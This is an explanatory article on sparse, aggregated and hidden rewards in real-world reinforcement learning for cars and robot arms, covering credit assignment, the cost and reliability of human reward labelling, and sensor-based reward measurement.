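# Sparse and aggregated rewards in real-world control, and the cost of labelling them

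## Why real controllers are rarely scored at every step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program (the agent) observes its situation (the state) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. After each action it may also receive a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists robotics and car driving among the applications of reinforcement learning.

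Take a car on a ten-minute drive across town. Its controller makes ten decisions a second, and each decision sets a steering angle and an acceleration, the two actions that Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, give as their example for a self-driving car. The state includes the car's position and velocity and whatever the sensors have picked up about the traffic. Ten minutes at this rate make 6,000 decisions. So one drive, or episode, has a horizon H of 6,000 steps and contains 6,000 state-action pairs, each of them one situation together with the action taken in it. If r₁ is the reward for the first pair, r₂ for the second and so on, the return of the drive is the sum

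G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₀₀₀

and a good policy is one whose drives have a high return on average.

Standard algorithms need the individual terms of this sum, and not only the total. Q-learning, one of the most common, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run worth of taking action a in state s. After every step it replaces the old estimate with a blend of the old estimate and a new one:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

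Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The update cannot run without r, the reward for this one step. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that an agent can hardly ever meet this requirement outside simulators, though it looks undemanding on paper.

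### Dense, sparse and aggregated rewards

Suppose first that every tenth of a second the car receives a reward equal to the distance it has gained towards its destination, minus a penalty for harsh braking. This is a dense reward because nearly every one of the 6,000 numbers carries some information about the action just before it.

Now suppose the car receives 1 on arrival, −1 for a crash and 0 at every other step. This is a sparse reward. The controller still receives 6,000 numbers, and on a successful drive 5,999 of them are zero. Those zeros are correct, because the designer who chose this reward values what happens at minute four only for its effect on whether the car arrives.

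In the third case every step has a worth of its own, as with the dense reward, but nobody reports it. A passenger or an evaluator gives one number when the drive is over, and that number stands for the total. This is an aggregated reward. In the model of Efroni and colleagues each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the learner sees which state-action pairs it visited and the sum of their rewards. Say the sum is 5,400. A drive that was slightly clumsy throughout, at 0.9 a step, produces that total. So does a drive that was flawless for nine minutes and worthless for one, because the car spent that minute a metre behind a lorry. The step rewards determine the total, but the total does not determine the step rewards. (An evaluator can also give totals for parts of the drive. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study this middle course, which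 on our drive might mean ten scores, one for each minute.)

Logs of the sparse drive and the aggregated drive can look identical, with 5,999 blank steps followed by a number. A blank in the sparse log is a measured zero, whereas a blank in the aggregated log means that no reward was recorded for that step. An engineer who fills those gaps with zeros keeps the right total but ends up with a false record of every step.

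Sparse and aggregated rewards are easily confused. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the research literature often confounds sparse rewards with delayed ones. For example, *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "sparse rewards" for experiments that take benchmark tasks with a reward at every step, withhold the rewards, and deliver the sum every third step. In the terms used here, that is an aggregated reward. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) calls a reward "delayed" if it arrives only at the end of the episode, and "sparse" if it arrives somewhere between immediately and at the end. The label is therefore a poor guide, and it is better to ask what a zero at minute four would mean.

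Whether a reward is sparse or aggregated can depend on what the designer wants. In *RL Token* (2026), a method for training robots on real hardware, a human supervisor marks each attempt as a success or failure when it ends, and the robot gets a reward of 1 or 0. The paper calls this a sparse binary reward, which is accurate if only success matters. If the robot's owner also cares how roughly it handled the object, the same mark is a coarse summary of many things that nobody recorded.

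Rewards can also be hidden, which is a different problem from sparsity. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they assume an untested action is valuable until a reward shows otherwise. An optimistic agent walks to the nearer coin without pushing the button and sees no reward, so it never revises its estimate and keeps collecting the small coin. Adding informative rewards in all the empty cells does not fix this. In the car, a passenger's discomfort might be a hidden reward of this kind, present at every moment but observable only when the car prompts the passenger, who may find the prompts a nuisance.

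### Where the per-step scores go missing

A car can measure its speed, distance, fuel consumption and lane position at every step. When researchers say that per-step rewards are unavailable, they mean that none of these measurements, alone or in some obvious combination, is what the designer wants to maximize.

One reason, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, is that much of a drive's value depends on how it ends, for instance on whether the car reached its goal. A left turn at minute three may avoid a traffic jam or begin a long detour, and a judge scoring it at that moment can only guess which.

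Even where a judge could score an action immediately, the score has to combine conflicting objectives. Suppose the car brakes because a pedestrian near the kerb might step out. The braking makes the drive safer, but less comfortable and slower. To turn this into one number, someone must decide how much comfort a given reduction in risk is worth, and apply the same weighting in similar situations. Du and colleagues call evaluating each driving action "difficult and onerous" because it involves safety, comfort and speed. Knox and colleagues give a much longer list, which includes obedience to the law, vehicle wear and effects on people outside the car, and they add that the right weights differ between manufacturers and between regions. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds weather and the type of road. The problem persists in newer driving systems. *A Survey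 on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists the compression of several objectives into one scalar among the causes of biased training and of a gap between offline metrics and safety on the road.

In some tasks, no one can say how much an individual action is worth. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. A person can taste the eggs and say whether they are good, but cannot score a single stroke of the whisk, because its value depends on the heat, the earlier strokes and what the robot does next. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about folding clothes. In other tasks, the quantity to be scored is well defined but the robot cannot perceive it, so someone has to supply cameras, sensors or a human expert.

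Efroni and colleagues consider a person who must assign a real number to every state-action pair of a self-driving car. The person might refuse because the work is endlessly repetitive, or might take longer than the designer can wait. They don't measure this, but a rough calculation supports their argument. At five seconds per score, labelling our ten-minute drive would take more than eight hours.

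In their other example, a company wants to optimise an interface with several stages, and standard reinforcement learning requires a score from the user at each stage. As the questions pile up, the user gets impatient and begins to rate the interface lower. The extra scores are expensive to collect and also inaccurate, because the user is now rating the questionnaire along with the interface, so asking fewer questions could give better data.

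### Why simulators hide the problem

Most people first meet reinforcement learning in a simulator, where rewards are easy to compute. A simulated car's distance from the centre of its lane is a variable in the program, as is the position of every pedestrian. To reward the car for keeping its distance from a pedestrian, a designer writes a line of code that subtracts one position from the other. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is simple with access to the true state but much harder in a real environment without special equipment, where the robot must obtain the reward from its own sensor readings. If the reward depends on where an object is, the robot must first perceive the object.

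Their experiments give some idea of how much the privileged access helps. In simulation, a three-fingered robot hand had to move an object to a target position. The experimenters gave the hand exact state information and returned the object to a starting position between attempts. Training with the simulator's true reward took about 200,000 samples to reach a set accuracy. With a reward learned from examples of success, the same algorithm needed about 700,000, more than three times as many. These are approximate counts over three runs of one task, so the ratio may not carry over to other tasks.

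Experience is also easy to collect in a simulator. *BEE* (2026) notes that every trial on a real robot takes time and wears out hardware. A method that needs millions of attempts to learn from a poor reward signal may therefore pass every simulated test and still be useless to someone with one robot arm and a month to train it.

### Credit assignment

An agent that receives a reward must work out which of its earlier actions led to it. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961, explaining that success comes after a vast number of decisions and the credit has to be divided among them. An ideal dense reward solves much of the problem by scoring each action's immediate effect, while a coarser reward leaves more for the algorithm to work out.

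Suppose the car picks the wrong lane at minute two, misses its exit as a result, and arrives late at minute ten. Its driving in the last few minutes may have been excellent. But according to Pignatelli and colleagues, most credit assignment methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for causation, so they credit or blame the actions just before an outcome whether or not those actions affected it. Discounting makes this worse. If each step reduces the weight of a later reward by 1%, a reward for arrival has lost more than 99% of its weight one minute (600 steps) before the car arrives, and practically nothing is left at minute two, when the car made the mistake.

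Sparse rewards also make success hard to discover. The controller has no success to learn from until the car has reached its destination at least once, and a car that steers at random will not get there. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration, which has to produce some successful episodes, from credit assignment, which has to learn from them. This distinction helps with diagnosis. If the log contains a fair number of successes and the policy still does not improve, the fault probably lies in credit assignment. They say it is an open question how many successes are enough.

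With an aggregated reward, successes may be plentiful, but the effect of each action is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that can learn from totals, weights its adjustment to every action in an episode by the episode's total reward. On a drive with a high total, a minute of tailgating is therefore reinforced as much as the nine good minutes. This error averages out, but that may take a great many drives. If each step's reward varies randomly between 0 and 1, independently of the rest, the total over H steps has a standard deviation of up to √(H/4), a bound that also appears in the analysis of Efroni and colleagues. For H = 6,000 this is about 39, while the immediate reward of a single action can change the total by at most 1. In the worst case, one would have to average about 1,500 drives to reduce the noise to that size. Methods that track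 which state-action pairs occurred in each drive also start from one number per drive, but they can do better because the same pairs recur in different combinations.

Current systems still face these problems. *RAD-2* (2026) describes a driving system that avoids optimising whole trajectories directly with reinforcement learning, because doing so under sparse rewards "remains notoriously difficult" due to credit assignment. Other systems shorten the stretch that a score covers. *FactorDrive* (2026) gives one reward to a planned path of eight points over four seconds. On our drive, one score would then cover 40 decisions instead of 6,000.

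### Five ways to supply the signal

One way to train a real controller is to write the reward by hand as a formula over quantities the system already knows. *PerlAD* (2026) does this for driving, with terms for collisions, lane-keeping, progress and distance. The policy drove badly when trained with the distance term alone and best with all four. The formula gives a dense signal without anyone having to label each step, but the designer must settle in advance every trade-off the car will meet.

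Another option is to measure a proxy for good behaviour. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to maximise the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. That reward is easy to obtain, but it does not account for speed or comfort. For many robot tasks, measuring a proxy requires sensors the robot does not have.

A third option is to ask people for scores, usually far fewer than one per step. The supervisor in *RL Token* gives one score per attempt, and *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) likewise assigns its robots a single 0 or 1 after each episode. These scores are quick to give, but they leave all the credit assignment to the algorithm.

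People also reveal what they want by how they act. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of competent behaviour, such as a person's driving, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Nobody has to score anything, but the method requires an assumption about how good the demonstrator is. The moments when a person takes over from the machine also reveal what that person wants. *BEE* learns from such corrections on real robots, although it learns a model of the correction rather than a reward.

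Finally, a trained model can do the scoring. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a model that scores driving trajectories, and uses it both to train driving policies and to choose among candidate trajectories at run time. Such a model can score as many drives as the available computing power allows. But it still needs examples of good scoring to learn from, and a policy trained on its scores will exploit the wrong ones as readily as the right ones.

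## What it costs to have people score behaviour

A person who scores a drive must first watch it, and on a long recording the watching can take more time than the scoring. A labelling budget has to cover both. Let V be the time one rater spends watching, n the number of scores the rater gives, and s the time per score. If k raters score the same drive independently at an hourly wage w, and F is that drive's share of the money spent on training raters and auditing their work, then

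cost = w · k · (V + n · s) + F

This example assumes that one rater scores the ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps and spends five seconds on each score. The table uses a wage of 20 dollars an hour, which *MAADBench* (2026) uses to estimate the cost of labelling logs from software agents. Both the five seconds and the wage are illustrative.

| Scores requested | Scoring time | Scoring plus viewing | Wages at $20 an hour |
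|---|---|---|---|
| One per step (6,000) | 8 h 20 min | 8 h 30 min | $170.00 |
| One per 30-second segment (20) | 1 min 40 s | 11 min 40 s | $3.89 |
| One for the whole drive | 5 s | 10 min 5 s | $3.36 |

Few designers will pay someone to spend a full working day scoring ten minutes of driving, so the more useful comparison is between the other two rows. A rater who watches the whole drive needs about 16% more time to give twenty scores than to give one, a difference of 95 seconds. These figures don't measure how much faster a controller learns from twenty scores.

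The same arithmetic works for any segment length. If each segment lasts L seconds, the rater gives V/L scores, and the total time is

V + (V/L) · s = V · (1 + s/L)

Scoring adds 17% to the viewing time with 30-second segments, doubles it with five-second segments, and makes it six times as long with one-second segments. The total time therefore rises little until a segment is nearly as short as the time it takes to score one.

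All this assumes that the rater has to watch the whole recording. If the designer only wants to know whether the car arrived, the rater can skip to the last ten seconds and then answer in five. Twenty segment scores then cost almost fifty times as much as the single verdict. A safety driver is in the car anyway, so their viewing time adds nothing to the labelling cost.

### Measured labelling times

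Five seconds is a realistic estimate for answering a simple question about a short piece of driving. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators took an average of 5.3 seconds to judge a planned manoeuvre in each of 151 difficult traffic scenes, or about 13 minutes for the whole set. Annotators saw camera images, the previous second of video and two trajectories, one from an expert driver and one from the planning software. They pressed one key if the planner's trajectory added a danger that the expert's did not have, another if it added none, and a third if the scene was impossible to judge.

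Sun and colleagues report that labels on one planner's output took a mean of 6.9 seconds each and a median of 4.9, so some scenes must have taken much longer than the rest. A budget should use the mean, because the employer pays for the hard scenes too. At 6.9 seconds per score, twenty scores cost 22% more than one. These annotators also had an easy task, because they could compare the output with an expert's trajectory. Annotators will probably take longer if they have to weigh safety against comfort and speed to choose a number.

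Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, had twelve annotators label 100 recordings of robot manipulation to compare four procedures that asked different types of question. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. Marking where each subtask ended took 1.1 minutes, marking stretches of clumsy or failed execution took 1.4, and marking both took 1.5. Two reviewers assessed every annotation and accepted it if it followed the protocol without revision. They accepted 76% of the numerical annotations, 96% of the subtask boundaries and 90% of the combined marks. If annotators must redo rejected work from scratch, and the acceptance rate stays the same, a usable minute of numerical scores takes about 3.4 minutes of labour, and a usable minute of combined marks about 1.7. Acceptance shows only that annotators followed the protocol, and they could still have misjudged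 the robot.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, had five annotators label recordings of a robot folding towels. In an eight-hour shift, one person could either mark subtask boundaries in 100 samples or label 250 samples by whether the robot was making progress, losing ground or standing still. If a sample is one whole recording, averaging 74 seconds, these rates come to about 3.9 and 1.6 minutes of work per minute of video. Subtask boundaries therefore took longer to label than progress, although Cao and colleagues had found them the quickest labels to produce.

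The two figures may differ because the procedures do, for example in how precisely an annotator must place a boundary. Cao and colleagues' scheme also counts an unmarked stretch as normal execution, so a clean recording needs very few quality marks. Timing a small pilot would give a designer a better estimate than either figure.

Papers report labelling prices less often than labelling times. *RoboAtom* (2026), a dataset that divides robot videos into short actions, reports a cost of about 100 dollars per hour of source video. A model proposes the segments, and people then correct the action descriptions and adjust the start and end frames. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 dollars would buy five hours of labour, while Cao and colleagues' combined marks take an hour and a half per hour of video. A ten-minute recording would then cost about 17 dollars to label at *RoboAtom*'s rate and 5 dollars at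 Cao and colleagues'. *RoboAtom*'s labels describe actions and include no judgement of how good they were, so a reward would cost extra.

### Reward sketching

An older technique gets a number for every step without asking people for each one separately. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), annotators move back and forth through a video of the robot and draw the reward as a curve between 0 and 1, showing how close the robot seems to its goal at each moment. A green zone at the top of the scale is reserved for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal.

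One annotator can score hundreds of frames a minute this way. At 300 a minute, a recording with 6,000 steps would take 20 minutes instead of more than eight hours. The annotator judges only some of the moments and scores the rest by drawing a line through them. This works when progress changes smoothly and a person can easily tell which of two moments is further along.

Cabi and colleagues warn that sketching works poorly for some tasks, including those where variable speed is important and those with repeated cycles, such as walking. Driving has a similar difficulty, because a curve of progress towards the destination would rise as the car covered distance, and a minute of tailgating would barely affect it. A designer could ask for a curve of driving quality instead, but Cabi and colleagues' experiments covered only manipulation, so they don't show whether people can draw such a curve consistently.

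Labelling takes hours even when people work fast. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds, at ten frames a second. People sketched rewards for 894 episodes for a task of lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one, and 585 for lifting a cloth. At 300 frames a minute, the stacking task alone would take up to about 13 hours. The two tasks with coloured objects used a store of about 37,900 episodes. People sketched only 2 to 3% of these for each task, and a trained model scored the rest.

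### Marking events and computing the numbers

For several recent robot datasets, people mark when events happen and a program computes the numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) did this in *TOPReward* for ManiRewardBench, which contains 653 recordings covering 130 manipulation tasks on four kinds of robot. Each task has an ordered list of subtasks, such as reaching for an object, grasping it and placing it. For every recording, an annotator enters the second at which each subtask starts and ends. Each subtask starts when the previous one ends, so a task with four subtasks requires five distinct times. A program uses these times to compute how much of the task is complete at any moment.

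Such a list cannot record a failed attempt. If the robot drops a block while placing it, picks it up and tries again, the annotator records one long placing stage, and the computed progress does not fall. This matters little for ManiRewardBench's main test of progress, which uses successful recordings (a separate set is used for telling success from failure), but more if the labels are used to train a controller that makes mistakes.

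Cao and colleagues' combined marks address this problem. In one of their recordings, a robot assembling a model aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks when it loses the screw it was about to insert. The annotator marks when things go wrong and when recovery begins. A program then sets progress back to 6/9 and holds it there, even while the robot carries a drill to the empty hole. Progress rises again once the robot starts to recover, and reaches 7/9 when the screw is in.

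The designers had to choose several numbers, although the annotator chose none. Within one attempt, normal execution earns progress 20 times as fast as clumsy execution. A failed attempt at inserting the screw can reach at most 95% of the subtask before it resets to zero, and it reaches 95% only if it lasts at least nine seconds. The designers set both limits by comparing successful demonstrations with deliberately induced failures in more than 20 trials. The procedure moves some of the work from the annotators to the designers, which is worthwhile if there are many recordings of the same task.

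Annotators can also record much more than a time at each mark. In *HELP* (2026), a method for improving robots after their initial training, the annotator first plans the task and then places points at meaningful moments, each with a positive or negative progress value. Each point also has five pieces of text, which describe the state, describe the action, explain the progress, analyse the success or failure, and plan a correction. Software can suggest moments to mark based on the motion of the arm and gripper. The text may be valuable for training models that reason about robot behaviour, but a designer who needs only a reward would be paying for a lot of unnecessary text.

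### Agreement between raters

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better. They were often inconsistent, however, in the overall scale of the rewards they drew. Suppose one annotator draws 0.2 for touching a block and 0.9 for lifting it, while another draws 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging the curves would mix two private scales, so Cabi and colleagues trained their reward model mainly on the order. For two frames x and y of the same episode, with sketched values s and predicted rewards r, the model incurs the penalty

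max{0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1} whenever s(y) − s(x) > 0.2

Both annotators' sketches put the lift more than 0.2 above the touch, so with either sketch the reward model is trained to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher for the lift than for the touch. A further penalty pushes the prediction above 0.9 for frames sketched in the success zone and below 0.7 for the others.

This remedy fails when each drive gets only one score, because the drive contains no second score to compare it with. Ranking two drives requires a scale that holds across drives, and usually across raters. A simple model of the problem is

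score = quality of the drive + rater's offset + random error

Efroni and colleagues analyse learning from episode totals in which the randomness averages out over many episodes, but a rater's consistent strictness or leniency may not. If one strict rater scores all the night drives, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the rater's strictness from bad driving in the dark. Assigning drives to raters at random prevents this, and the designer can then subtract each rater's average score. Showing every rater the same examples of a poor, a middling and a good drive also helps. Alternatively, the designer can ask raters to compare drives instead of scoring them.

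Coarser questions can produce good agreement. In Sun and colleagues' driving study, three researchers who judged whether a planned trajectory added a danger reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If both answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that two raters agreed about 86% of the time. Sun and colleagues excluded scenes labelled "not sure" when they compared the annotators, so agreement across all the scenes a car encounters could be lower. *RoboGaze* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated robot videos, sorts failures into 30 types within six broader dimensions. It aggregates results by dimension because annotators agree at that level but have trouble with finer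 distinctions.

Hiring more raters per drive reduces random error, but it is not always the best use of the money. Suppose the designer wants the average quality of a policy and can pay for B ratings. Let σ_d be the variation between drives and σ_r the random error of a rater. With k raters per drive, the B ratings cover B/k drives, and the variance of the estimated average is

(σ_d² + σ_r²/k) / (B/k) = (k · σ_d² + σ_r²) / B

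This is smallest at k = 1, so if recorded drives are plentiful, it is better to score three drives once each than one drive three times. The calculation changes if every drive uses scarce robot time, or if each label has to be right, as in a test set. Measuring how well the raters agree also requires some drives that several people have scored.

### Training and checking the raters

The term F in the cost formula can be large. Sun and colleagues had two annotators who were not researchers on the project, and their labels were less consistent than those of the three researchers. They struggled to imagine the car's motion from a trajectory drawn over a camera image. Two of the researchers' labels had been similarly noisy at first, because only the third researcher knew the labelling logic and the full list of dangers. After the team added more worked examples to the instructions, most of the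 gap between the researchers closed. The team did not have time to give the non-researchers the same training, so it is uncertain how well the instructions would work for hired staff.

Checking labels can cost more than producing them. *MAADBench* gives figures for one benchmark of software-agent logs, in which the first annotator spends 35 minutes on a log and four others then verify it for 20 minutes each. Each log therefore takes 115 minutes, or about 38 dollars at 20 dollars an hour, and verification accounts for 70% of that. These figures may not carry over to robot videos, and four rounds of verification is a lot, but a budget based only on the first annotator's time would have covered less than a third of the total.

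*Event2Reward* (2026), a method for learning robot rewards, checks annotations more selectively. Ten people annotated 8,146 robot recordings, one person to each, without seeing an earlier annotation apparently made by a machine. The two annotations had the same main category in 87.56% of cases. A third party reviewed the 1,370 recordings that the comparison flagged, and auditors inspected 800 of the remaining 6,776, of which 26 (3.25%) needed revised annotations. The review and audit together gave about 27% of the recordings a second human check. *Event2Reward* notes that agreement on the main category does not establish agreement on when each event began and ended, so a designer who needs accurate timing would have to audit it separately.

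### Live scores arrive late

Raters can also score while the machine is acting, which saves a second viewing. The classic example is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this signal for each state-action pair and chooses the action with the highest predicted signal.

People take time to notice something, judge it and press a button. By then the agent has moved on, and a program that credits the latest action will often credit the wrong one. TAMER deals with this by spreading each signal over recent actions. If f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and the signal arrives at time t, an action that began at time b and ended at time e receives the weight

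∫ f(x) dx, from x = t − e to x = t − b

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action.

Suppose a passenger's reaction delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Our car makes ten decisions a second, so each score is split equally among six decisions, during which the car travels about eight metres at 50 km/h. A live score for a single step is therefore closer to a score for a short segment with imprecise boundaries. If the passenger is slower than the program assumes, the credit goes to decisions made after the one that caused the reaction, and more data will not correct the error.

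A rater who works from a recording can pause and rewind, which removes most of this problem, but then the designer has to pay for the viewing time.

### Drift, fatigue and relabelling

The formula treats a rater's hundredth score as equal to the first, but a tired rater may miss things. Some disagreements in Sun and colleagues' study arose because an annotator overlooked a small deviation, such as a car drifting onto a double yellow line, that was visible with the on-screen magnifier. A rater's standards can also shift. Someone who has just watched twenty bad drives may be generous to a mediocre one, and a live trainer may stop praising behaviour that the agent has mastered.

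Drift in raters' standards does the most damage when they score recordings in the order the controller produced them, because a gradual rise in generosity then looks like learning. Shuffling the recordings avoids this without adding to the labelling bill. To measure the drift, a designer can have each rater score a few clips twice and compare the two scores. If one clip in twenty is a repeat, the bill rises by about 5%.

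Annotators may have to add more labels after training begins. Cabi and colleagues found that early policies often exploited "delusions", meaning behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. An annotator then had to sketch rewards for some of these episodes before the team retrained the reward model and the policy. The team typically went through this cycle two or three times per task. In another experiment, a robot learned to insert a USB key while a person corrected its reward model. Each run began with 100 annotated demonstrations. The success rate rose above 80% over eight hours, during which the annotator added about 65 sketches.

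*HELP* notes that the same motion can be progress under one instruction and harmful under another, so a new instruction may also require new labels for old recordings. Cabi and colleagues collected separate sketches for lifting the green object and for stacking it, although both tasks drew on the same store of recordings.

When the scoring rule changes, how much of the existing labelling can be reused depends on what the raters recorded. If Cao and colleagues decided that clumsy execution should earn progress half as fast as normal execution, instead of a twentieth as fast, a program could recompute every curve from the existing marks. If they divided the task into different subtasks, annotators would have to mark new boundaries. If the car's manufacturer decided after a year that comfort should count for twice as much, it could apply the new weights to separate marks for each harsh stop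 and near miss. But if raters had given each drive only an overall score, they would have to watch the drives again, because that score has the old weights built in.

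## What it costs to measure reward with equipment

A per-step reward costs nearly nothing if a meter already measures what the designer wants. A cooling plant has electricity meters, so a program can subtract the previous reading from the current one and use the negative of the difference as the reward for that step. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in tests of controllers at two real facilities.

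An electricity meter covers only part of the objective. Luo and colleagues name evaluation and keeping within operating constraints among their difficulties. The meter doesn't measure whether the people in the building are comfortable. It also doesn't show how much energy the old controller would have used in the same weather, so a saving of 9% is an estimate, even though the energy use is measured.

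Reward is harder to measure in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to keep the plasma at a chosen current and shape. Magnetic sensors around the chamber measure the current fairly directly, but software has to infer the shape from magnetic readings. The team trained the controller in a simulator, where the shape is available at every step.

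In driving and robot manipulation, most of the reward depends on objects outside the vehicle or robot, so measuring it requires paying for sensors, maps, trackers and software that turn the scene into numbers.

### What a driving reward has to sense

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that scores planned trajectories, shows what a driving reward requires. A program moves a simulated car along a four-second plan and scores the plan for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. The benchmark's recordings come from a car with eight cameras and five laser scanners. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), each recorded frame also needs the car's motion, the tracks of surrounding road users, map elements and the next four seconds of human driving.

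To detect a collision, the program checks whether the car's outline overlaps a box around another road user, so it needs the position, size and heading of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby. An at-fault collision sets the whole score to zero, so a box a few centimetres too wide can give a safe plan a score of zero. If the tracker misses a cyclist, a policy that hits them still gets full marks. Leaving the road also sets the score to zero, and errors in detecting this come from the map and the car's estimate of its own position.

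To score the car's distance to others, *NAVSIM* projects the car forward at its current speed and heading, and gives zero if it would hit something within a set time. Suppose the limit is one second, and the car is 10.2 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is 1.02 seconds, so the plan passes. If the tracker draws the lorry half a metre too long, the time falls to 0.97 seconds and the plan fails.

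Measuring lane position requires a map of lane centrelines and a positioning system accurate to a fraction of a lane. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lane-keeping rule in a later version of the benchmark. A plan fails if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centreline for 20 consecutive steps, or two seconds, not counting steps inside intersections. If the positioning system always places the car 0.3 metres too far right, a car that stays 0.25 metres right of centre will fail. Random jitter tends to hide real violations instead, because a single reading below 0.5 metres restarts the count.

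Measuring progress requires a route as well as the car's position. *NAVSIM* divides the distance the car gains along the route by an estimate of how far a rule-based planner could safely have gone. Without that estimate, a car stuck in a queue would get a low score for waiting. But the planner relies on the same boxes and map, so a phantom obstacle in its path lowers the estimate and gives a slow plan too high a score.

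Comfort is the cheapest term to measure, because it depends only on the car's own acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An accelerometer measures acceleration directly. Calculating it from positions is much less reliable. With ten readings a second, a one-centimetre error in one position produces a false acceleration of up to 2 m/s², which is as much as fairly firm braking.

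The first version of *NAVSIM* leaves traffic lights, stop signs and fuel efficiency unmeasured. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) had to construct approximate positions for traffic elements, because the map annotations give their state but not their precise location.

### When the human driver fails the test

Scoring the recorded human driver is an easy way to find errors in the instrumentation. *NAVSIM* drops every scene in which the human scores below 0.8, partly to remove scenes with inaccurate bounding boxes. Because inaccurate boxes and bad driving both lower the score, this filter also removes scenes that the human handled poorly.

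The later version adds a rule that disregards a violation if the human driver committed it too. The driver may have had a good reason, such as crossing the centreline to pass a parked van. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the rule, acknowledges that it may hide important failures, because human driving is not always a good standard for safety.

The rule causes more trouble when a program uses it to write training labels. Guo and colleagues examined the labels for GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses among 16,384 candidate trajectories. If the human failed a term, the label generator marked every candidate as passing it, including any that swerved for no reason. This erased a distinction that training would have used in 11,237 of 103,288 scenes, or about 11%. Most of these scenes involved lane keeping, and typically 14,391 of the candidates had failed the term.

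The damage carried over to the trained planner. In ordinary scenes, it gave a passing candidate a higher lane-keeping score than a failing one about 98% of the time. In scenes where the rule had applied, it did so 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues then trained the planner a little further on either the original measurements or the overwritten labels. Training on the original measurements improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points in the affected scenes but made successive plans less consistent. The overall benchmark score did not distinguish the two versions, so a designer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

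### Sensors for robot arms

A robot arm may need new sensors for each task, whereas a car uses mostly the same ones on every drive. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) lists equipment that earlier projects had used: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to measure the state of a door. It calls having to set up such equipment for every task a significant bottleneck.

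Some tasks are much easier to instrument than others. An engineer can hide sensors inside a door, as *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) points out, but measuring how a robot pours a liquid would be complicated and would change how the scene looks. A policy that works from camera images may then learn to rely on a marker or cable that will be missing outside the laboratory.

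Careful task design can replace a sensor. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot learning to put a block into a shape-sorting cube. The robot held the cube in its left hand during training, so the position of that arm gave the position of the cube. That arm could also move the cube between attempts.

Alternatively, engineers can extract the reward from camera images. Zhu and colleagues describe two versions of this, a full computer vision system that detects the objects and a set of task-specific rules applied to the pixels. Ibarz and colleagues object that a hand-designed vision system partly defeats the purpose of learning from images. (A trained model can also predict rewards from images, as Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding DINO*. A later section covers such models.)

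### A cheap success check

A yes-or-no reward can need far less equipment. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins, using one ordinary camera over each arm's shoulder. An attempt earned 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end, and 0 otherwise. Each earlier step carried a penalty of 0.05 to encourage speed, and an attempt lasted at most 20 steps.

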